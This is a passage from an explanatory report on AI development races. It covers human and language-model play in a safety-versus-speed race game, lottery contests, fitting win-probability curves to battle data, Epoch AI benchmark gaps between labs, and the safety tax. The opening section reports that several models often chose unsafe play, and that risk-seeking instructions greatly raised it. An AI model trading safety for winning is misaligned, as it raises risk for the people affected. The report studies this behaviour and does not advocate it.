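| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
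|---|---|---|---|
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at the 10 percent level and in almost none at 90 percent. Its overall rate of 33 percent implies that it was nearly always safe at 60 percent too. These choices give the highest payoff at each level if two identical players must both be safe or both be unsafe, so an extreme policy is not necessarily a mistake, particularly for a model playing against a copy of itself.

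People varied much more than the language models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and all eleven appeared among the human players. Claude Opus 5 used only two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Some of this contrast comes from the design, since the human sequences came from 340 different people, while each set of 60 model sequences came from a single model. Still, the result suggests that copies of one model are a poor substitute for an industry of different labs.

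A model can also come close to the human average while playing differently from people. When the researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was almost the same as theirs. Claude Sonnet 5 was the closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent. People were still hard to predict, and the program scored 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

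Instructions affected the models far more than risk attitudes affected people. Telling a model to act as a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies used such models to make development decisions, the wording of the instructions could matter more than the incentives of the race.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that laggards take more risks. When it was told to seek risk, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurred because unsafe choices create leads, a problem that also affects the human data.

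It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing, and 27 failed. The researchers ran their detailed test only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the main seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. When the story around the game changed but the rules stayed the same, its share of unsafe choices varied between zero and about a third. Larger models may do much better, but we can't determine from their choices alone whether they were following a reasoned strategy or reacting to the prompt.

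### Contests in which luck matters

Laboratory contests test a broader part of the theory, because a player who puts in less effort can still win. Most use the ratio form with m = 1, which works like a lottery in which each unit of money buys one ticket. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013), the main survey, covers 30 such studies. In the first, from 1989, two players competed for $8, and the equilibrium was for each to spend $2. On average they spent significantly more, and 28 of the 30 studies found significant overspending. The median excess was 72 percent, and in several studies players lost money on average.

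Some of this comes from a desire to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of players still paid to compete for it. Confusion also contributes. In another experiment, four players competed for 120 points, where equilibrium spending is 22.5 each. Players who could spend up to 60 points spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0, close to the averages of 30 and 20 that random choices would have produced.

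Random mistakes raise spending in a typical lottery contest because the equilibrium lies in the lower half of what players may spend. In an AI race, where safety runs from 0 to 1, the same mistakes would pull choices toward the middle. People would then be safer than predicted in a steep race, where the equilibrium at parity may be 0.2, and less safe in a race where it is 1. Fernández Domingos and Han's results fit this pattern, since their simulated population was almost entirely unsafe or almost entirely safe, while real players stayed between 56 and 64 percent. We therefore can't assume from the 72 percent figure that labs will cut safety by that much more than the models predict.

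Overspending is measured against equilibrium spending per player, which falls as the number of players grows, so overspending can rise even when each player spends the same amount. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits the same 30 studies, in which earlier analyses had found more overspending when there are more contestants. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, the excess rose from 30 percent with two players to 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Those figures imply that each player spent roughly the same amount in all three cases, about 33, 30 and 33 percent of the prize.

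#### When the rule changes

Of the games studied in the laboratory, the rank-order tournament is the most similar to the logistic race. It adds a random shock to each player's effort, as the derivation of the logistic curve does, but the shocks need not have a Gumbel distribution. A short survey, *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024), reports that overspending is common in lottery contests but not consistently found in tournaments, where average effort is often close to the equilibrium.

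This is mildly encouraging for models with a difference form, but it doesn't show that people understand differences better than ratios. Overspending also depends on how costs rise with effort, what feedback players get and how the experimenter describes the game, all of which vary between studies. A direct test would change only the rule.

One experiment in the survey compared two rules in the same game, in which an attacker wins by breaking any one link of a network that a defender tries to protect. Behavior supported the theory when the higher effort at a link always won, but not when a lottery decided each link. Luck may make good play harder to learn, because players can lose after a sensible choice or win after a wasteful one. If so, equilibrium predictions may be least reliable at low or moderate steepness, where the logistic model differs most from a race that the higher effort always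 wins.

Predictions about direction have done better than predictions about amounts. A later review, Sheremeta (2018), concludes that experiments support most of the directional predictions, including that weaker players become discouraged. For an AI race, this is more reason to trust a claim such as "steeper races are less safe" than a claim that safety will be exactly 0.5. The logistic race itself would be easy to test, since an experimenter could draw the winner from the curve at each steepness. With a = 1, W = 1 and C = 0, equal players should choose a safety level of 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.2 at m = 10.

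### How laggards respond

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, found that people invest the same amount against weaker and equal opponents, but less against stronger ones. This discouragement seems to conflict with the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In the logistic race, the developer that is behind usually gives up more safety than its rival.

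The two results are compatible because spending money and neglecting safety affect a losing player differently. Money spent in an ordinary contest is gone whether the player wins or loses, so a player who will probably lose has good reason to save it. In the basic AI race model, a side's own lack of safety can hurt it only if it wins, so a side that is behind has less to fear from neglecting safety.

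The AI race played by people has this second kind of cost, and after a safe round, the players who were behind behaved somewhat as the theory predicts. Their motive is less certain, because a player with no hope of catching up still earned 1.4 points more per round by being unsafe, and losers faced no risk. Players who were behind may therefore have played unsafely to try to win, to collect those points, or to respond in kind to an unsafe rival.

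A real lab that falls behind pays for its chips whether or not it wins, which is a reason to spend less or leave the race. If it stays in, it also has a reason to take less care with the system it builds. Neither AI race experiment let players drop out or choose how much to spend, so players who fell behind could respond only by changing how much care they took with safety.

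## What field data can say about the curve

An experimenter can choose the steepness of a race and then watch how people play. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer the steepness from who won past contests, as they have done for battles and sports. No race to superintelligence has finished, so the data for AI show only how far apart the developers are during the race.

### Estimating the steepness

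Suppose a researcher knows the lead dᵢ that side 1 had in each of a number of past contests, and sets yᵢ to 1 if side 1 won and 0 if it lost. Logistic regression finds the m that makes the recorded results most probable. That value solves

Σ dᵢ·(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, with pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−m·dᵢ))

so predicted and actual wins balance when each contest counts in proportion to its lead. To fit the ratio form instead, the researcher replaces each lead with the difference between the logarithms of the two efforts.

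The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate from the true value, is approximately

1/√(Σ dᵢ²·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ))

A contest between equals adds nothing to this sum, because each side wins half the time whatever m is, and a very lopsided one adds little, because the stronger side nearly always wins.

Suppose the true value of m is 1 and one side has a lead of 1 in each of twenty races. The stronger side wins each race with probability 0.73, so p·(1 − p) is 0.197 and the sum over the twenty races is 3.93. The standard error is 0.50. A 95 percent range extends about two standard errors each way, so m could lie anywhere from about 0, where performance doesn't matter, to 2, where a side with the same lead wins 88 percent of the time.

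When every lead is 1, the estimate is simply the logarithm of wins divided by losses:

| Races the stronger side wins, out of 20 | Estimated m |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 1.10 |
| 17 | 1.73 |
| 20 | No finite value |

If m is really 1, the stronger side wins exactly 12 races 8 percent of the time and exactly 17 races 11 percent of the time, so either estimate could plausibly arise by chance. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 500 races.

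This uncertainty greatly affects predictions about safety. If the true m is 4 and the lead is 0.25 in every race, the stronger side again wins 73 percent of the time, but the standard error of m is now 2, so the range for m runs from about 0 to 8. For equal sides with a = 1, W = 1 and C = 0, this range covers every safety level from 1 down to 0.25.

### Why real contests are harder

The example assumes the researcher knows each side's lead exactly. Jia and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't observe effort and have to use a substitute, such as the number of soldiers or casualties in a war. Morale, intelligence and logistics also help decide battles, but nobody has a good way to add them to a count of soldiers. Random errors in the measured lead usually make the curve look flatter than it is, because some contests that appear lopsided in the data were actually close.

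Contestants can also adjust their effort to the result they expect. Hao Jia faced this problem when comparing win probability functions on data from the National Basketball Association. A team that is far ahead late in a game often rests its best players, and a team that has already secured first place, or has no chance of reaching the playoffs, may stop trying. Jia therefore dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and every regular-season game after March 31.

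In AI, success probably increases later effort, because a lab that seems likely to win can attract more money and better staff. A regression that ignored this would attribute to money some wins that the lab's earlier success had already made likely, so the estimated curve would be too steep.

The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes a side's effort but affects the result in no other way. Researchers studying civil conflict have used rainfall. For AI, one candidate would be an accident at a chip factory that delayed one lab's supply but not its rival's. Chip export restrictions would be a weaker choice, because governments may target the rivals they think are most likely to catch up.

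Jia and colleagues also list the economist Uwe Sunde's standards for choosing data, which he proposed in a study of professional tennis. Contests between two individuals are best, because teams add coordination problems and free riding, and a third contestant makes alliances possible. The contestants should know the prize and each other's characteristics beforehand, and the result shouldn't affect later contests. AI development meets none of these standards well. Several large organizations compete for a prize whose size they can only guess, and each round affects the resources they bring to the next.

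The results must also be mixed enough to compare the contestants. For every way of dividing the contestants into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Otherwise, the data put no limit on how much stronger one group could be, which is why the earlier example of twenty wins out of twenty gave no finite estimate.

Even good data may not identify the exact curve. Jia and colleagues describe a 1965 study in which the probit predicted three sets of data better than the logistic, and a 1966 study in which the logistic did better on all six sets. A 1983 survey concluded that a reliable test between them would take an unrealistic amount of data. A later analysis of the 1986 National League baseball season found little difference. Since the two curves nearly coincide in close contests, the choice between them matters little for most uses of the model. The choice between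 gaps and ratios matters more, and researchers can test which fits better if the contests vary enough in size.

### What battles show

Battles are useful for this test because armies range from a few thousand soldiers to many tens of thousands. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, used records of 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe that list the winner, the loser and the number of soldiers on each side. Hwang entered each battle as a win or a loss by coin toss. The regressions allowed for differences between particular armies and wars.

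Hwang fitted the difference form, the ratio form and a more general rule that contains both. In the general rule, one more soldier in a battle between two armies of size x raises the chance of winning by

m/(4·x^ρ)

This is the difference form at ρ = 0 and the ratio form at ρ = 1.

| | Difference form | Ratio form | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | m = 0.020 per 1,000 soldiers | m = 0.70 | ρ = 1.13 |
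| Standard error | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Correct predictions, out of 315 | 206 | 213 | 212 |
| Log-likelihood | −200.8 | −188.2 | −188.1 |

The ratio form predicts only seven more battles correctly, but the log-likelihood also accounts for how confident each prediction was, with values closer to zero being better. The gap of 12.6 means the recorded results are about 300,000 times as probable under the fitted ratio form as under the fitted difference form. The general rule also favors the ratio form, since a 95 percent range for ρ, from about 0.7 to 1.55, includes 1 and excludes 0.

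This is good evidence against using raw troop numbers in the difference form, but not against the logistic curve, since the ratio form is a logistic in the logarithm of army size. For AI, the closest equivalent is a ratio form in compute.

The steepness varied much more. Hwang also fitted the ratio form to 188 observations from World War II and found m = 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. At that value, a two-to-one advantage gives a 91 percent chance of winning, compared with 62 percent in the seventeenth-century battles. The World War II data use ratios of combat power, a broader measure than the number of soldiers, so better measurement may explain part of the difference. Because the data contain only ratios, Hwang couldn't fit the difference form to them.

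Commanders also choose when to fight, and an outnumbered army that accepts battle often has some other advantage, such as better ground, which would make numbers seem less decisive than they are. Hwang's later *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2012) again estimates ρ from seventeenth-century and World War II battles and studies what it implies for military spending and the choice between war and settlement.

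Data on whole wars support the idea that strength raises the chance of winning. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Research Data: Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win wars against other states, whether or not they were also wealthier or democratic. Their regressions used the probit, so they don't show whether the logistic would fit better. The two estimates of m from battles differ by a factor of five, and neither battles nor wars provide a value that a modeler could transfer to AI.

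### How far apart AI developers are

The best current measurements of AI leads come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That rate gives a rough way to convert a gap in points into months.

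The next table does this for the best model each of eight developers had released by August 2, 2026. The last column is an original calculation from Epoch AI's scores.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
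| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |

The top two models' scores were too close to tell which was ahead. Epoch AI's 90 percent range was 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The leading model can also change within weeks. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but no later model led for as long as 100 days.

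Counting leading models exaggerates how often the lead changes hands, because a new leading model often comes from the company that was already ahead. By a count from Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from one company to another nine times in that period, about once every three months. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models, Anthropic 3 and Google 2. Some of these changes may not be real, since Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, even one smaller than the margin of error.

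The leading country has changed less often than the leading company. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind, with an average of 7.

#### Closed and open-weight models

Another comparison is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. For January to late May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

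The length of the gap depends heavily on the method. It is four months if an open model counts as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better, and six months if the open model has to score higher. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is about seven months. A researcher fitting a curve per month of lead could therefore get quite different values of m from the same models.

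The gap also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI adds that its general estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading closed labs don't always release their best systems.

Converting these leads into chances of winning requires knowing the curve's steepness, κ. With Gan's fitted κ of 0.075 per month, a lead of seven months gives a 63 percent chance of winning against a single rival. If κ were twice as large, the same lead would give a 74 percent chance.

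### Why a benchmark lead is neither an investment nor a win

A benchmark score measures what a lab got for its effort, which also depends on ideas, data and luck. The equations instead require each side's effort and the final result. A model trained with much less compute can still score higher. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored about three points higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but a nearly eightfold difference would be hard to explain by error alone.

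Owning more hardware doesn't guarantee a lead either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. Three months earlier, the best model from xAI, part of SpaceX, was about seven months behind the leader.

Scores are closer to performance than to capability in the model's sense, because each lab does its chosen safety work before release. Two labs with the same score may therefore differ in capability if one spent more of its resources on safety. To recover the lead Δ, a researcher would have to add back the performance each lab gave up for safety.

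A lab could also lead the index for years and then lose the race to superintelligence, or the commercial prize in Gan's model, to a rival with a better final system. Counting each of the 17 leading models as the winner of a separate race would still give fewer observations than the twenty in the example, and those observations wouldn't be independent. It would also make a company that releases many small improvements appear to win more races than one that waits to release a large one.

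### Measuring the safety tax

The share of computing power or staff that a lab devotes to safety doesn't measure the safety tax, because it shows neither how much performance the lab loses nor how much safety it adds. Two labs that devote the same share may lose different amounts of performance, and one may add much less safety if it works on the wrong problems. Some of what a company counts as safety work can also improve its product. For instance, training a model to follow instructions reliably may make it both safer and more useful.

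The performance a lab gives up for safety is the easier part to measure. A lab could train the same model with and without a safety measure, then compare scores and training costs. Delays can also be roughly converted into points. When the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a lab that holds back a finished model for a month of tests loses about 1.2 points relative to the frontier. That is more than the gap between the top two developers in August 2026, so a month of testing could decide which company appears to lead. The lab may lose much less ground in the long race, because it can train its next model while it tests the current one.

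The amount of safety added is much harder to measure. In the model, it is a change in the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, so researchers can't estimate it by counting past cases. They can measure something narrower, such as how often an AI system breaks a rule in a test, but would then need a separate argument linking that rate to the chance of catastrophe.

Without data on safety, even the estimate of m can be badly wrong. In the earlier race with m = 4, a = 1, W = 1 and C = 0, one side has a lead of 0.31 but wins only 60 percent of the time because it uses most of that lead to be more careful. A researcher who saw only the leads and winners of many such races would estimate m as ln(1.5)/0.31, or about 1.3. At that steepness, the formula for equal sides predicts full safety and no risk of catastrophe, but the true risk at parity is 50 percent.
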